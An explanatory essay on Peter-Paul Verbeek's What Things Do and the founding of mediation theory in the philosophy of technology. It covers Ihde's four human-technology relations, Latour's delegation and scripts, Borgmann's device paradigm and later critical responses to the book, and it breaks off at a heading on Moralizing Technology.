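# Peter-Paul Verbeek's "What Things Do" and the founding of mediation theory

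## The question Verbeek took up, and what Ihde and Latour had supplied by 2000

*What Things Do* (2005), by the Dutch philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek, examines how artifacts affect the people who live with them. Artifacts here are made objects in use, such as glasses, microwave ovens and speed bumps. Verbeek proposes that they mediate, which means that they help to shape both how the world appears to people and how people act in it. He rejects two familiar views, that a technology is a neutral tool and everything depends on what people do with it, and that technology is a force that determines how a society lives. The approach that grew out of his idea of technological mediation is called mediation theory.

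Verbeek wrote the book in Dutch as his doctoral dissertation at the University of Twente. The Amsterdam press Boom published it in 2000 as *De daadkracht der dingen*, roughly "the power of things to act". Pennsylvania State University Press published the English edition in 2005, and the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research helped pay for it. The translator was Robert P. Crease, a philosopher at Stony Brook in New York. Don Ihde, the American philosopher on whose work much of the book rests, also taught there, and Verbeek thanks him in the preface for his "unremitting efforts" to bring the translation about.

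Verbeek lists no changes in the preface, so it is hard to tell how far the two editions differ. The English text cites several works from 2001, so he must have updated at least the references, and he notes on page 121 that the chapter on Ihde thoroughly revises an overview he published that year. Neither fact is evidence that he changed the argument. He had already published the core of that argument in a 1999 Dutch article, *Techniek in het geding*, in a journal issue about things that also included papers on souvenirs, the paperclip and food in nursing homes. Hans Harbers and Sjaak Koenis introduced the issue in *De bindkracht der dingen* (1999), and their title, "the binding power of things", resembles the one Verbeek gave his book a year later.

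### Phenomenology and intentionality

The book belongs to phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies the relation between people and the world as they experience it. Edmund Husserl founded it in response to a nineteenth-century dispute between idealists, who held that everything we know of reality is a product of consciousness, and realists, who held that knowledge mirrors a world outside consciousness. Husserl proposed to suspend the question of whether anything outside corresponds to what we experience, a step he called the *epochè*, and to study what remains. Appearances and the consciousness in which they appear both remain, and neither occurs without the other. Consciousness is always directed at something, since nobody sees without seeing something or remembers without remembering something. Husserl called this directedness intentionality, a term that does not imply having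 a purpose here.

Husserl's successors found consciousness too narrow a starting point. Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote instead of "being-in-the-world", because people mostly deal with things and only occasionally contemplate them. Phenomenology also became linked with existential philosophy, whose theme is that people have to give shape to their own lives. From then on, phenomenologists had two kinds of questions about any subject. Hermeneutic questions concern interpretation, or how the world presents itself to people and comes to mean something, while existential questions concern action, or how people lead their lives in that world. Verbeek draws this distinction on page 111 and organizes most of his book around it.

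By the time Verbeek wrote, phenomenology had a doubtful reputation. Many phenomenologists had claimed to recover an original world that science strips of its meaning. In a 1991 lecture, the Dutch psychiatrist J. H. van den Berg asked his listeners whether they had ever drunk H2O, and added that real people drink water. Verbeek also objects to treating the scientific description as the only true one, but he gives up the idea of an original world. A tree is one thing to a climber, another to a botanist who studies its sap and another to someone who wants to build a table, and Verbeek calls these disclosures equally true (p. 105). Ihde had already coined the name postphenomenology for a phenomenology that studies relations between people, technologies and the world and gives up the search for an unmediated reality behind them. Verbeek adopted the name and gave it a more radical sense.

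### The charge against Jaspers and Heidegger

Two German philosophers had asked phenomenology's questions about technology before Verbeek, and both reached gloomy conclusions. Karl Jaspers asked the existential question. In *Man in the Modern Age* (1931), he described technology as a demonic power that people had summoned and that had then turned against them. He observed that the world's population had grown from 850 million in 1800 to 1.8 billion, and that so many people could stay alive only through mass production and the organization it requires. In his view, this turned people into interchangeable cogs, hardly able to exist as individuals. Jaspers later softened his position, arguing that technology has no goals of its own, so it is neutral in itself and people are responsible for what they make of it.

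Heidegger asked the hermeneutic question. His later work treats technology primarily as a way of disclosing reality, rather than as a collection of machines. Disclosed in this way, everything appears as stock, raw material on call for human use. In his view, people do not choose this outlook. It comes from the prevailing understanding of what it is to *be*, which differs from one epoch to the next. People can prepare for a new understanding but cannot bring it about.

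Verbeek makes the same criticism of Jaspers and Heidegger. Each asked what must be in place before technology can exist, found an answer (the system of mass production for Jaspers, a technological way of thinking for Heidegger), and then described this condition as if it were technology itself. This reasoning goes back to Immanuel Kant, whose transcendental philosophy looks for the conditions that make knowledge possible. Verbeek accepts the search for conditions but objects to treating them as the whole of the matter, which he calls transcendentalism (pp. 7, 100). He compares it with the mistake of Orpheus, who lost Eurydice by looking back. For example, railway passengers need not see the landscape as something to manipulate, even if nobody could have built the railway without first seeing nature that way.

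In the 1999 article, Verbeek had tested the charge on Heidegger's own example, a hydroelectric plant in the Rhine. Heidegger calls the plant and its grid interlocking *consequences* of the ordering of electrical energy. Verbeek takes this word to mean that engineers can put a plant in the Rhine because the river, like everything else, already counts as a resource. This leaves no room to ask what a particular machine contributes, although Heidegger seems at first to describe just that when he says that the Rhine appears as a supplier of water pressure once the plant is there. Since one word is thin evidence, Verbeek also cites Günter Seubold, whose detailed study of technology in Heidegger's work found the same order of dependence.

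Seubold saw nothing to regret in it. The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg had also attacked Heidegger as too abstract, arguing that he could not distinguish electricity from atom bombs and so had nothing to offer anyone who wanted better technology. Verbeek agreed, but he expected Heidegger's followers to dismiss this criticism, since they see the wish for better technology as another expression of the will to control. His own argument rests on ordinary cases. A friend on the telephone is still a person and not a stock of material, and woods seen from a car or an aeroplane do not look like firewood. Verbeek admits that these examples are trivial but thinks their triviality makes the blind spot plainer. They count against the claim that technology allows only one way of seeing, but much less against the weaker claim that one outlook prevails in a culture as a whole. To answer that weaker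 claim, he needed an account of what particular artifacts do.

He found the beginnings of one in an early work of Heidegger's, *Being and Time* (1927), which analyses tools in use. A person who is hammering attends to the work and hardly at all to the hammer, and Heidegger called this unobtrusive presence readiness-to-hand. A tool is always a tool for something, much as consciousness is always consciousness of something. In this analysis, the equipment people use shapes their dealings with the world, and the explanation does not depend on an epoch of being.

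Meanwhile, sociologists and historians had studied particular technologies and found no autonomous force. Wiebe Bijker, a leading figure in the Social Construction of Technology school, traced the modern bicycle to a struggle between groups who wanted different things from it and who thought some earlier models too dangerous. Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod studied the microwave oven, which shops first sold to men alongside video recorders and stereos. When that market was saturated, manufacturers replaced the complicated controls with picture buttons and sold the oven to women as a kitchen appliance.

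Verbeek accepted these findings as an answer to determinism but, on pages 101 to 104, not as a philosophy of technology. Treating the bicycle as nothing but the outcome of what social groups wanted again explains an artifact by its conditions. But artifacts also have effects. A microwave oven makes it easy to heat a frozen meal for one person, and families who own a microwave may stop eating together. That effect depends on the oven as well as on shops stocking such meals and people being willing to eat them. Bruno Latour, the French philosopher and anthropologist, avoided the fault by counting things among the participants. Yet he showed little interest in what Jaspers and Heidegger had asked about technology, which was what it means for human existence and for people's access to reality. Verbeek wanted to keep their questions and ask them about artifacts.

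### Ihde: four relations and multistability

Ihde had been working in this direction since the 1970s. His best-known contribution is the classification of human-technology relations in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990). He started from Heidegger's hammer and Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man who feels the street through his cane without paying attention to the cane itself. Ihde writes unmediated perception as I–world and perception through an artifact as I–technology–world. He uses "unmediated" only to mean that no artifact is involved, and does not suppose that anyone perceives without interpreting.

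Verbeek sets out the relations on pages 125 to 128:

| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology) → world | Glasses |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology–world) | Thermometer |
| Alterity | I → technology (–world) | Ticket machine |
| Background | I (–technology/world) | Central heating |

The arrow shows what a person is directed at. The brackets join the terms that work as a unit in the first two schemas and enclose what has receded from attention in the other two.

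People who wear glasses look through them, not at them. Ihde calls this transparency. It requires clear lenses, and with other artifacts it sometimes requires skill. A dentist can feel decay through a probe where a layman would feel only a bumpy tooth. The artifact should also show the world at a size that suits the human body, which is why a planet in a telescope looks about as large as a blood cell under a microscope.

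A thermometer works differently, because someone who reads one learns how cold it is without feeling the cold. The instrument represents the temperature, and the reader has to know what the figure stands for. A philosophy of technology course on FutureLearn, an online teaching platform, gives the further example of a metal detector, whose beep represents metal the user has not seen. In both cases the user is directed at the world as the instrument represents it, rather than at the instrument or the world alone, which is why the brackets enclose both.

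In an alterity relation (from the Latin for "other"), people interact with the technology itself. A ticket machine takes money, gives route information and signals an error when the traveller presses the wrong button, so using it resembles dealing with a person. Ihde calls the technology a "quasi-other" because it is never fully an other. A driver may be fond of a car, but the car is always less of an other than a horse, which can disobey its rider or rear at the sight of a rabbit. Central heating, by contrast, switches itself on and off without anyone operating it, and the people in the house notice what it contributed when a storm cuts the power.

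Ihde places embodiment, hermeneutic and alterity relations on a continuum. At one end the artifact is almost part of the user, at the other it stands opposite the user, and the thermometer lies somewhere between. The scheme therefore allows for borderline cases. It also classifies relations rather than objects, so a pair of glasses falls under a different relation when the wearer takes them off to look for a scratch and no longer sees through them.

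Ihde discusses such changes in an artifact's role under the name multistability. He explains it with the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see as a cube from above or from below, and can learn to see as a flat picture of a six-legged insect in its web. None of these is what the drawing really is, and each is stable while it lasts. He argues that artifacts likewise have no identity apart from their use. Inventors developed the early typewriter to help blind and partially sighted people, but it became a writing machine for nearly everyone. In the 1930s Australian gold prospectors left sardine cans behind in New Guinea, and the inhabitants made them the centrepieces of their headgear. Conversely, people in different cultures can reach the same goal by different means. Western sailors crossed the ocean with chart and compass, while South Sea islanders steered by birds, wave patterns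 and the clouds over islands.

Verbeek's illustration on pages 116 and 117 is less secure than the sardine cans and the typewriter. The political theorist Langdon Winner had popularized the story of the planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built low overpasses on the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. Verbeek points out that the overpasses lost much of this effect once poorer people also owned cars. But he adds in a footnote that other scholars had checked the bus timetables and that the overpasses had probably never stopped a bus.

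An artifact can be multistable and still incline its users toward certain ways of using it, which Ihde calls "technological intentionality". A fountain pen is slow, so a writer has time to rethink a sentence several times before it is on paper. A typewriter favours a style closer to speech, and a word processor lets the writer rearrange passages freely. One can still write chattily with a pen, but it is less likely. Verbeek's own example, which he used in both the article and the book, comes from a 1996 newspaper report. The mayor of Cluj in Romania wanted to shorten the handles of the rakes in the public gardens because the gardeners spent too much time leaning on them. If the rake had been a neutral means of raking, the mayor would have had no reason to change it.

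### Latour: actants, mediation and scripts

Latour came to technology from the study of scientific laboratories. His approach, actor-network theory, describes people and things in the same terms. Because the word "actor" suggests a human being, he preferred "actant" for anything that makes a difference to what happens. Actants become what they are through their links with one another, rather than having a fixed nature beforehand. Without petrol, roads, refineries and mechanics, a car is just metal and synthetic material. In his account, scientific facts come out of networks that include both researchers and the things they study, so people do not invent reality. He objected to explaining a fact by society alone as much as to explaining it by nature alone.

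In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) extended this to technology to, as he put it, give activity back to objects. He opens with the American quarrel over guns, in which one side says that guns kill people and the other that people kill people. Latour thinks neither side can quite mean it, since no supporter of gun control believes a gun fires by itself and no opponent believes it makes no difference to the shooting. He then distinguishes four senses in which a technology mediates, which Verbeek explains on pages 155 to 161.

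The first is what Latour calls translation. Suppose a man wants revenge but is too weak to hurt his enemy. In Latour's terms, his "program of action" is blocked. Latour uses the phrase for the functions of artifacts as well as the intentions of people, so the gun has a program too. When the man takes up the gun, the two form a new actant whose program is to kill. Both the man and the gun are changed by this combination. Neither original program included killing as such.

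The question of who fired therefore has no simple answer, because the person and the gun shoot together. Latour calls this composition, and writes that action is "simply not a property of humans but of an association of ...". A milder example is a hotel manager who wants guests to hand in their keys. Some guests do so when asked, and more do when there is a sign at the desk. When the manager attaches a heavy weight to each key, most of the rest comply because they want to be rid of it, not out of any new sense of duty. At each step the manager enlists another actant, and the guests' wishes change along with their behaviour.

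Reversible black-boxing explains why people seldom notice such associations. During a lecture, an overhead projector is one silent object with one function. When it breaks down, it becomes a collection of bulbs, lenses, screws and repairmen, each with its own history. After the repair, it is one object again. Verbeek remarks that Latour makes the same point here as Heidegger did about broken tools in *Being and Time*, though Latour believed Heidegger had nothing to teach him on the subject.

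Latour considered delegation the most important of the four. His example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers who would not slow down to protect the students now slow down to protect their suspension. The engineers have delegated a policeman's task to a piece of concrete, which slows traffic day and night without the policeman or the engineers being there. As with the gun, a program of action has changed, but the medium has changed too, because the shape of the road now does what the words on a traffic sign did before.

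The idea of a script, which Latour developed with the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, follows closely from delegation. A script is the behaviour that an artifact invites from its users, as if it carried built-in instructions. Latour illustrates it with a door, in an essay on the "missing masses" that sociologists overlook. Walls without an opening would make a tomb, but an opening lets in dust, rats and above all the cold. A door solves the problem if somebody shuts it, and a spring can take over that task. But a strong spring may slam the door into the next person's face, so people learn to walk through briskly and not too close behind one another. Put into words, the script would be a list of commands such as "walk quickly through". Users can disobey it by ignoring the artifact or finding another use for it, so designers try to foresee what sort of people will come through the door.

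Latour was critical of phenomenology, the tradition Ihde came from. In *We Have Never Been Modern* (published in English in 1993), he compared the phenomenologists' intentionality to a slender footbridge over the gap between subject and object, which in his view they had only widened. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he complained that phenomenology permanently ties its adherents to the human standpoint. Anyone who wanted to combine his account of action with Ihde's account of perception first had to deal with that objection.

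## The theory in the 2005 book: how artifacts shape perception and action

Verbeek's answer to Latour rests on a correction he makes to Ihde one chapter earlier. Ihde's schema for perception through an artifact, I–technology–world, puts the artifact between a person and a world. It reads as if both were already complete and the artifact only changed what the person perceives of the world. Verbeek objects on page 129 that this brings back the old split between subject and object. Ihde later wrote, in *Expanding Hermeneutics* (1998), that subject and object arise together, but he did not connect this idea with his four relations.

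### How an artifact helps to form both person and world

Earlier phenomenologists held that people and their world are always bound up with each other. Verbeek makes the stronger claim that they constitute each other (p. 112). Through their dealings with the world, people become who they are and the world becomes what it is for them. An artifact involved in those dealings therefore helps to form both. He calls the results "subjectivity", the particular way in which someone is present in the world, and "objectivity", the particular way in which the world is present to someone. Neither term refers to bias or impartiality here.

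Verbeek starts with his own glasses. Without them he cannot drive or play the piano, and he writes rather poorly. People who use a wheelchair encounter many objects as obstacles, and they greet, talk and eat from a sitting position, which affects how they relate to the person they are talking to.

Verbeek does not claim that people invent the world or that artifacts manufacture people. His theory requires something to disclose and someone to disclose it, even though nobody can know either apart from their relation. Otherwise, he writes on page 164, subject and object would have to create each other out of nothing, like Baron Münchhausen pulling himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. This requirement is a transcendental assumption, which is consistent with Verbeek's criticism of transcendentalism because he objected only to treating such conditions as the whole of the matter.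 But his examples do not prove the stronger claim that subject and object are constituted in their relation. Someone could agree that glasses change what a person can do and see, and still think that the person was there before the glasses. To accept the stronger claim, one also has to accept the phenomenological premise that nobody can describe a person apart from a world.

### Amplification and reduction

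An artifact always strengthens some aspects of what people perceive through it and weakens others. Ihde called these effects amplification and reduction. A telephone carries a voice much further than anyone can shout, but the speakers cannot see or touch each other. A telescope shows details of the moon but hides the night sky around it.

Ihde calls the size of the change its contrast. Glasses have low contrast, because the wearer sees much the same world as before, with a frame around it. Binoculars and telescopes cut out more of the surroundings. A microscope shows things further removed from daily life, such as the cells of a tree. A spectrogram, a band of coloured stripes that records the light of a star, has the highest contrast of these. It looks nothing like the star, yet an astronomer can work out the star's chemical composition from it.

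Verbeek also explains why contrast matters for meaning (pp. 133–135). Someone wearing glasses can interpret a tree in as many ways as someone without them. When people read an instrument instead of looking through it, its designer has already decided which aspect of the world will appear and in what form. A spectrogram of a star, for example, leaves only the star's chemistry to interpret.

Van den Berg, the psychiatrist who had asked his listeners about H2O, thought that such instruments impoverish the world. He once looked through binoculars at a wooden baluster lying in the garden below his balcony. The garden disappeared from view, and the baluster seemed unreal to him, because he thought that enlarging a thing takes away its own dimension. He calculated that a microscope that enlarges five hundred times would turn the wood into a tree some five kilometres tall. He thought the cells it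 revealed had no meaning in themselves, and he learned nothing from them about the tree he knew. Verbeek credits him with seeing that an instrument already affects what a thing can mean at the moment of looking, a point Ihde had neglected. But van den Berg considered only what is lost by using instruments. An infrared photograph of trees loses depth and everything that is not visual, but it also shows more clearly than the naked eye which trees are diseased.

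Ihde had concentrated on the wider frameworks in which people make sense of what they see. He called these macroperception, and called perception through the senses microperception. Prenatal tests, for example, mean that parents partly decide whether to have a child with a certain condition, and they cannot avoid that decision. In science, radio telescopes present objects that nobody could otherwise perceive, so Ihde concluded that instruments help to constitute what scientists study. In *Materializing Morality*, an article on the ethics of design, Verbeek (2006) used the example of ultrasound to connect the two levels. A scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents then see the fetus in terms of health and disease, and of their ability to prevent the birth of a child with the syndrome.

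### Latour's objection and the view from inside

Latour objected that phenomenologists keep the gap between subject and object and never leave the human standpoint. In *Pandora's Hope*, he added that they abandon science to a cold, inhuman world and reserve the rich, lived one for people. Verbeek grants much of this (pp. 162–168). He accepts that classical phenomenologists started from subject and object as two poles, and he dislikes their contrast between cold science and warm life as much as Latour does. In his own version of phenomenology, however, the poles emerge from the relation between them. He quotes Latour's remark that "objects and subjects are made simultaneously" as evidence that they agree on this point.

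Latour traces the networks through which people and things come to be what they are, and he does so from outside, as an analyst who can move between standpoints. Verbeek studies people's relations with things that already exist, and he does so from inside, from the position of someone who is experiencing or doing something. In Latour's terms, Verbeek's home computer is the outcome of a network that includes hardware manufacturers, the university and the colleague who brought it over by car, and its link with Verbeek is one more association. From inside, there is more to describe about that link. Verbeek attends to his text and hardly to the machine, and he meets other people through the machine by email. His chains have only three members (a person, an artifact, and the world or another person), while Latour's can be any length, but Verbeek can describe the links in finer detail.

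This makes the two approaches compatible but does not refute Latour. Verbeek accepts the central charge, that people cannot leave the human standpoint in everyday life. He does not consider this a defect, because everyone experiences a difference between self and other and between people and things, and a philosophy of everyday life has to account for it. Latour was trying to describe the world without starting from that difference. He also wanted the analyst's vocabulary to be as sparse as possible, to avoid imposing a theory on the people he studied, whereas Verbeek wanted the richest vocabulary he could build. Someone who shares Latour's aims therefore has little reason to want Verbeek's supplement.

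### What became of Latour's vocabulary

Verbeek then goes through Latour's terms one by one (pp. 168–171). He drops association, since he already has more precise words for how a person and an artifact are connected. He also drops black-boxing, which concerns the hidden origins of an artifact, because he wants to know what the artifact does once people use it.

Verbeek keeps Latour's concept of delegation but finds it one-sided. Latour had promised to treat people and things alike, yet in nearly all his examples, such as the speed bump, people delegate tasks to things. This suggests that artifacts do only what someone has put into them. Verbeek therefore adds delegation from things to people. He finds it implicit in Latour's admiration for a hydraulic door closer that draws its energy from everyone who pushes the door open, so that they do part of the door's work. He also points to effects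 that nobody intended, such as a revolving door that keeps out the draught but makes it almost impossible to enter in a wheelchair. This example supports his point about intentions better than his point about delegation, since the door gives the wheelchair user no task.

Verbeek changes Latour's concept of translation most. Latour uses it to describe how a program of action changes when actants join, whereas Verbeek uses it to describe how the action itself changes. The weight on the hotel key makes guests experience the key as a nuisance, so they treat it differently and hand it in. Verbeek gives translation a structure that parallels amplification and reduction, in which an artifact invites some actions and inhibits others. A speed bump, for example, invites slow driving and inhibits fast driving. Invitation ranges from mild suggestion to near compulsion, and inhibition can extend to making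 an action impossible.

By the 2006 article, Verbeek had dropped the new definition and was again writing about translating programs of action. For example, a person's program "prepare meals quickly" combines with the microwave's program "heating food quickly", and the result may be a habit of eating instant meals alone. The article also narrows delegation to the deliberate inscription of scripts and intentionalities, the one-way sense he had criticized in the book.

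### Borgmann's fireplace and the CD player

Ihde and Latour supplied accounts of perception and action, but Jaspers had asked what kind of life people lead with technology. To address that question, Verbeek turned to Albert Borgmann, a German-American philosopher strongly influenced by Heidegger. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Borgmann looks for a pattern in the objects people use and calls it the device paradigm.

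Borgmann's main example is heating. A household with a fireplace had to chop wood or buy coal, keep the fire going and gather round it to stay warm. Borgmann calls the fireplace a thing, because using it also involves people with its surroundings. Central heating is a device, because it separates a commodity, warmth, from the machinery that produces it and keeps that machinery out of sight as far as possible. Warmth has become available, which for Borgmann means "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy", and the people in the house need only turn a dial. As devices replace things, he argues, people consume more and engage less with the world and one another. He cites studies of how Americans spent their time, which found that reading, sport, politics, music, crafts, museums, voluntary work and several other activities together took up less than a quarter of the time spent watching television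 (p. 179).

Borgmann would keep devices, but he wants people to use the room that devices create for what he calls focal practices, such as long-distance running or cooking and sharing a meal. These practices take dedication and skill, and are worth doing for their own sake.

Verbeek replies that Borgmann uses "engagement" in two senses, effort and meaningful involvement (pp. 186–188). Drawing water and gathering wood took effort, but people did these things because they needed water and wood. A focal practice, such as running a marathon, has its meaning in itself. Saving effort does not necessarily take away meaning, and devices may even create opportunities for it. Someone with a CD player can listen intently to Bach's cello suites without finding a cellist, and students with an electronic piano can practise without disturbing the neighbours. When a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede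 while Verbeek was writing the book, people who had followed the disaster on television offered help to the victims. Devices do not always reduce effort, either. Cockburn and Ormrod had found cooks who used the speed of the microwave to season each person's meal differently, which made cooking more complicated.

These cases refute the claim that devices lead only to disengaged consumption. They are weaker evidence against the claim that disengagement is usual. Borgmann's figures concern how people spend most of their free time, and Verbeek offers no comparable figures for engaged listening or viewing. In *Devices of Engagement*, Verbeek (2002) had made the same argument and extended it to Borgmann's later work on information technology.

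Verbeek keeps Borgmann's idea that artifacts affect people's involvement with the world, and adds that people can be involved with the artifact itself, its surroundings, or what it makes available. A CD player inhibits making music and needs hardly any attention, but it invites involvement with the music. A pianist is directed at both the music and the keys, so the piano never withdraws as completely as Heidegger's hammer. Heidegger contrasted readiness-to-hand, the state of a tool that withdraws in use, with presence-at-hand, the state of a broken tool that has become an object of attention. Verbeek treats them as the ends of a continuum, with the piano somewhere between (p. 194).

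### The vocabulary and the train journey

On page 196, Verbeek sets out his concepts in two columns, which correspond to phenomenology's hermeneutic and existential questions. The main entries are these:

| | Hermeneutic | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How reality appears to people | How people appear in their world |
| What takes shape | Experience | Existence |
| What artifacts mediate | Perception and interpretation | Action and involvement |
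| The change | Transformation | Translation |
| Its structure | Amplification and reduction | Invitation and inhibition |
| What is constituted | Objectivity | Subjectivity |
| Most relevant relations | Embodiment, hermeneutic | Embodiment, alterity |

The table separates perception and action more sharply than the theory does. It assigns objectivity to one column and subjectivity to the other, but Verbeek argues on pages 130 and 171 that perception and action each help to form both, so the division is best read as one of emphasis. The last row omits background relations, even though central heating, Borgmann's leading example of a device, is also a standard example of a background relation. The shorter table in the 2006 article leaves out involvement and adds delegation and multistability, which Verbeek applies to both perception and action.

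Verbeek shows how the terms work together with the example of using a personal digital assistant on the train (pp. 197–199). This pocket computer weighed a few ounces and had a calendar, an address book, a word processor and email. In existential terms, it invites its owner to write and inhibits looking at the landscape or talking to other passengers, unless one of them asks about the device. Writing an article on it may be absorbing in itself, while taking minutes is more likely to be mere effort. Because the device is small, expensive and fragile, its owner keeps track of it like a wallet, even when it is switched off, and so is involved with the artifact itself, in an alterity relation. During writing, the device is mostly embodied, but typing errors on the tiny on-screen keyboard keep drawing attention back to it.

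In hermeneutic terms, the owner's world shrinks to a text, and the screen shows only a small part of it. Verbeek therefore advises using the device for first drafts or nearly finished documents. But the device also lets its owner edit the text, which a printed copy does not. Email reduces a correspondent to written words, yet without it that person would not be present on the train at all. It also gives the writer more time to consider a reply than conversation does.

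The example is one man's experience of one device, and its value lies in what the vocabulary helps him notice. Verbeek observes that the device can relieve the pressure of work, because some of it gets done on the way, but can also deprive its owner of a restful journey, because work is now possible at any moment. The vocabulary does not enable him to predict which effect will prevail for a given person.

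### Designing products that people keep

The final chapter applies the theory to industrial design, where designers usually consider a product's function and its meaning. The Dutch design theorist Wim Muller gives the example of a yacht, which its owner can sail but which also displays status. Verbeek argues that mediation belongs to neither category (pp. 207–209). A rectangular dining table, unlike a round one, has a head. A theorist of signs would say that the rectangular table refers to a culture in which families sit by rank at meals, but Verbeek is interested in how the table itself seats them that way. The table's function is to let people put down their plates and sit close together, and the arrangement of the guests is a by-product, whether or not the host intended it. He accepts that signs can influence behaviour too, but designers who consider only function and meaning will overlook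 the effects of a product's physical presence.

Verbeek applies the point to waste. Eternally Yours, a Dutch organization of industrial designers, had noticed that people discard many products that still work or are easy to repair. He supports this with a 1992 survey of 20,000 people for the Dutch environment ministry. Cleaner manufacturing does not solve the problem if owners soon tire of their products. The group therefore wanted to extend what it called a product's psychological lifetime, which is how long its owner still wants it.

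Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Eugene Rochberg-Halton asked people which of their possessions were special to them and why. Furniture, art and photographs ranked high, often because of the memories attached to them. Designers can hardly build memories into a new product, and few people will cherish a coffee maker as they do an heirloom. Verbeek therefore looks for attachment in everyday use. Someone who values a heater only for its warmth can replace it with any other heater, so for attachment to form, using a product has to involve its owner with the object itself.

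Sven Adolph's electric heater, designed at the Cranbrook Academy of Art in Michigan, does this. Its ceramic elements stand one inside another, each open at the top and along one side. Users turn them to direct the heat, and can sit around the heater in the middle of the room as they would around a campfire. Like any of Borgmann's devices, it supplies warmth from a socket, but it leaves part of the work to its users. This is the delegation from things to people that Verbeek had added to Latour's account. Verbeek concedes that people seldom throw radiators away anyway. He also says that philosophical analysis cannot establish whether people will become attached to such products, only that attachment is unlikely if nothing involves them with the material object (p. 233).

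## Objections to the book and Verbeek's replies since 2005

Early reviewers welcomed Verbeek's turn to design. In *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts*, Evan Selinger (2005) presented the pages on Eternally Yours as a model of the "empirical turn", in which philosophers study particular technologies instead of Technology as a whole. He thought the book made Verbeek a leading figure in the field. He disagreed with Verbeek only about whether the book had gone beyond Ihde.

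### Ihde's "I" and "world"

On page 113, Verbeek writes that Ihde wanted a phenomenology without centres or foundations but never showed what it would look like. Verbeek offers a "more radical" one of his own. Selinger replies that the next few pages mostly restate Ihde. In those pages, Verbeek explains technological intentionality and multistability, using Ihde's Necker cube as the illustration. He then uses Robert Moses's overpasses, which Ihde had also discussed, to extend the idea of technological intentionality (p. 116).

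Selinger also rejects Verbeek's complaint that the schema I–technology–world seems to treat person and world as ready-made (p. 129). He thinks Verbeek reads too much into the words "I" and "world". Ihde uses them only as starting clues, and then shows how each takes its character from its relations with the rest. People, technologies and the world all change one another.

Verbeek's book supports Selinger's reading of Ihde. On page 122, Verbeek quotes Ihde as saying that a phenomenologist always starts from the relation between the experiencer and the field of experience. The quotation comes from *Technology and the Lifeworld*, which Verbeek faults seven pages later for ignoring the problem. But Selinger quotes no passage in which Ihde applies this idea to his four relations, which is the link Verbeek found missing. Verbeek stated outright what Ihde had left readers to infer, which is useful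 but hardly radical. Selinger does not dispute Verbeek's larger additions, which concern action and the meaning of things at the moment of looking.

### Borgmann on realism and on what people actually do

Albert Borgmann, whose device paradigm Verbeek had criticized in the book, published *Review of Peter-Paul Verbeek's What Things Do* in August 2005. He called the chapter on his work fair and careful, and accepted that devices such as the CD player can support engagement. He also raised two objections, though he thought neither damaged the book's central concern.

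Borgmann first questions the claim on page 112 that subject and object constitute each other. He considers it a truism that people and reality shape one another, so Verbeek must mean something more. If we can separate the person's contribution from the world's, he argues, the result is ordinary realism, and if we cannot, nothing recognizable as constitution is left and the claim is incoherent. Borgmann thinks Verbeek's transcendental assumption brings him closer to realism. He finds the assumption neither new nor radical, and thinks Verbeek could drop it without losing any of his criticisms or proposals.

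Verbeek could resist the second half of this dilemma, because he can compare life with and without his glasses (p. 130) without first sorting out what comes from him and what comes from the world. But a realist can make the same comparison. Verbeek's analyses of the speed bump and the ceramic heater do not require the stronger claim either, so Borgmann is right that the applied part of the theory can do without it.

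Borgmann's other objection concerns Verbeek's claim that the CD player is "in most cases" more engaging than consumptive. Verbeek supports this by saying that people *can* listen intently to Bach, and Borgmann asks whether they do. Answering that would require evidence about the combined effect of all the devices people own, which Borgmann is sure is depressing in the United States. He suggests that explaining this effect may take something like Heidegger's account of technology as a whole. *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* (2024) makes a related objection, that postphenomenology lacks a concept of technology.

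This objection is harder to answer than the one about realism. Verbeek had given up general claims about Technology to study artifacts one at a time, and such studies do not by themselves support a judgment about a way of life. Borgmann's remedy has its own weakness, since a comprehensive account of technology cannot be used to decide which devices to change. Borgmann also recognized that calling people's habits depressing requires moral norms. He quoted Verbeek's remark on page 234 that product design is "unavoidably a moral activity", and expected Verbeek's generation to take on the ethical work this implied.

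### The symposium of 2009

In 2009 *Human Studies* published three responses to the book and a reply from Verbeek. In *Review of P.-P. Verbeek, What things do*, Feenberg (2009) called Verbeek's synthesis a useful starting point rather than a destination. In *What things still don't do*, David Kaplan (2009) praised him for bringing Jaspers into the discussion and reading Latour in light of Ihde. But he thought Verbeek had failed to analyse the conditions in which people produce things, criticize the politics of design and use, or appreciate what liberal moral and political theory can contribute to judging technology.

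Verbeek neglected production deliberately, since he wanted to study what artifacts do rather than where they come from. The text gives more support to Kaplan's complaint about politics. When Verbeek discusses the microwave oven that manufacturers simplified for women, he attributes the stereotyping to the oven's meaning rather than its material presence (pp. 5–6), and moves on to family meals. He saw the political issue but left it outside what he wanted to develop.

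In *From assigning to designing technological agency*, Katinka Waelbers asked what exactly mediation means, how the agency of artifacts differs from that of people, and how to assign responsibility to people when an artifact has mediated the outcome of their action. These questions are pressing because "agency" in everyday language refers to capacities that set people apart from things, whereas Verbeek often means only that an artifact helps to shape action and perception.

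In *Let's make things better*, Verbeek discussed method, the relation between analytic and continental philosophy, metaphysics, politics and liberalism. The method of *What Things Do* was meant to start from concrete artifacts while still asking philosophical questions about them (p. 6). He calls his metaphysics non-modernist because it gives up the radical separation between active human subjects and passive objects, but he does not deny that people differ from things. In a later exchange, he contrasted his view with Latour's principle of symmetry, which analyses people and things in the same terms. He wrote that a mirror image is symmetrical to its original, but people and artifacts interact, and it remains important to distinguish them.

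Verbeek wants designers to consider deliberately how their products will influence people. Liberals, who generally want people to decide for themselves how to live, can reasonably ask who gave designers the authority to steer anyone. The concept of freedom in Verbeek's next book bears directly on this question.

### *Moralizing Technology* and the ultrasound scan

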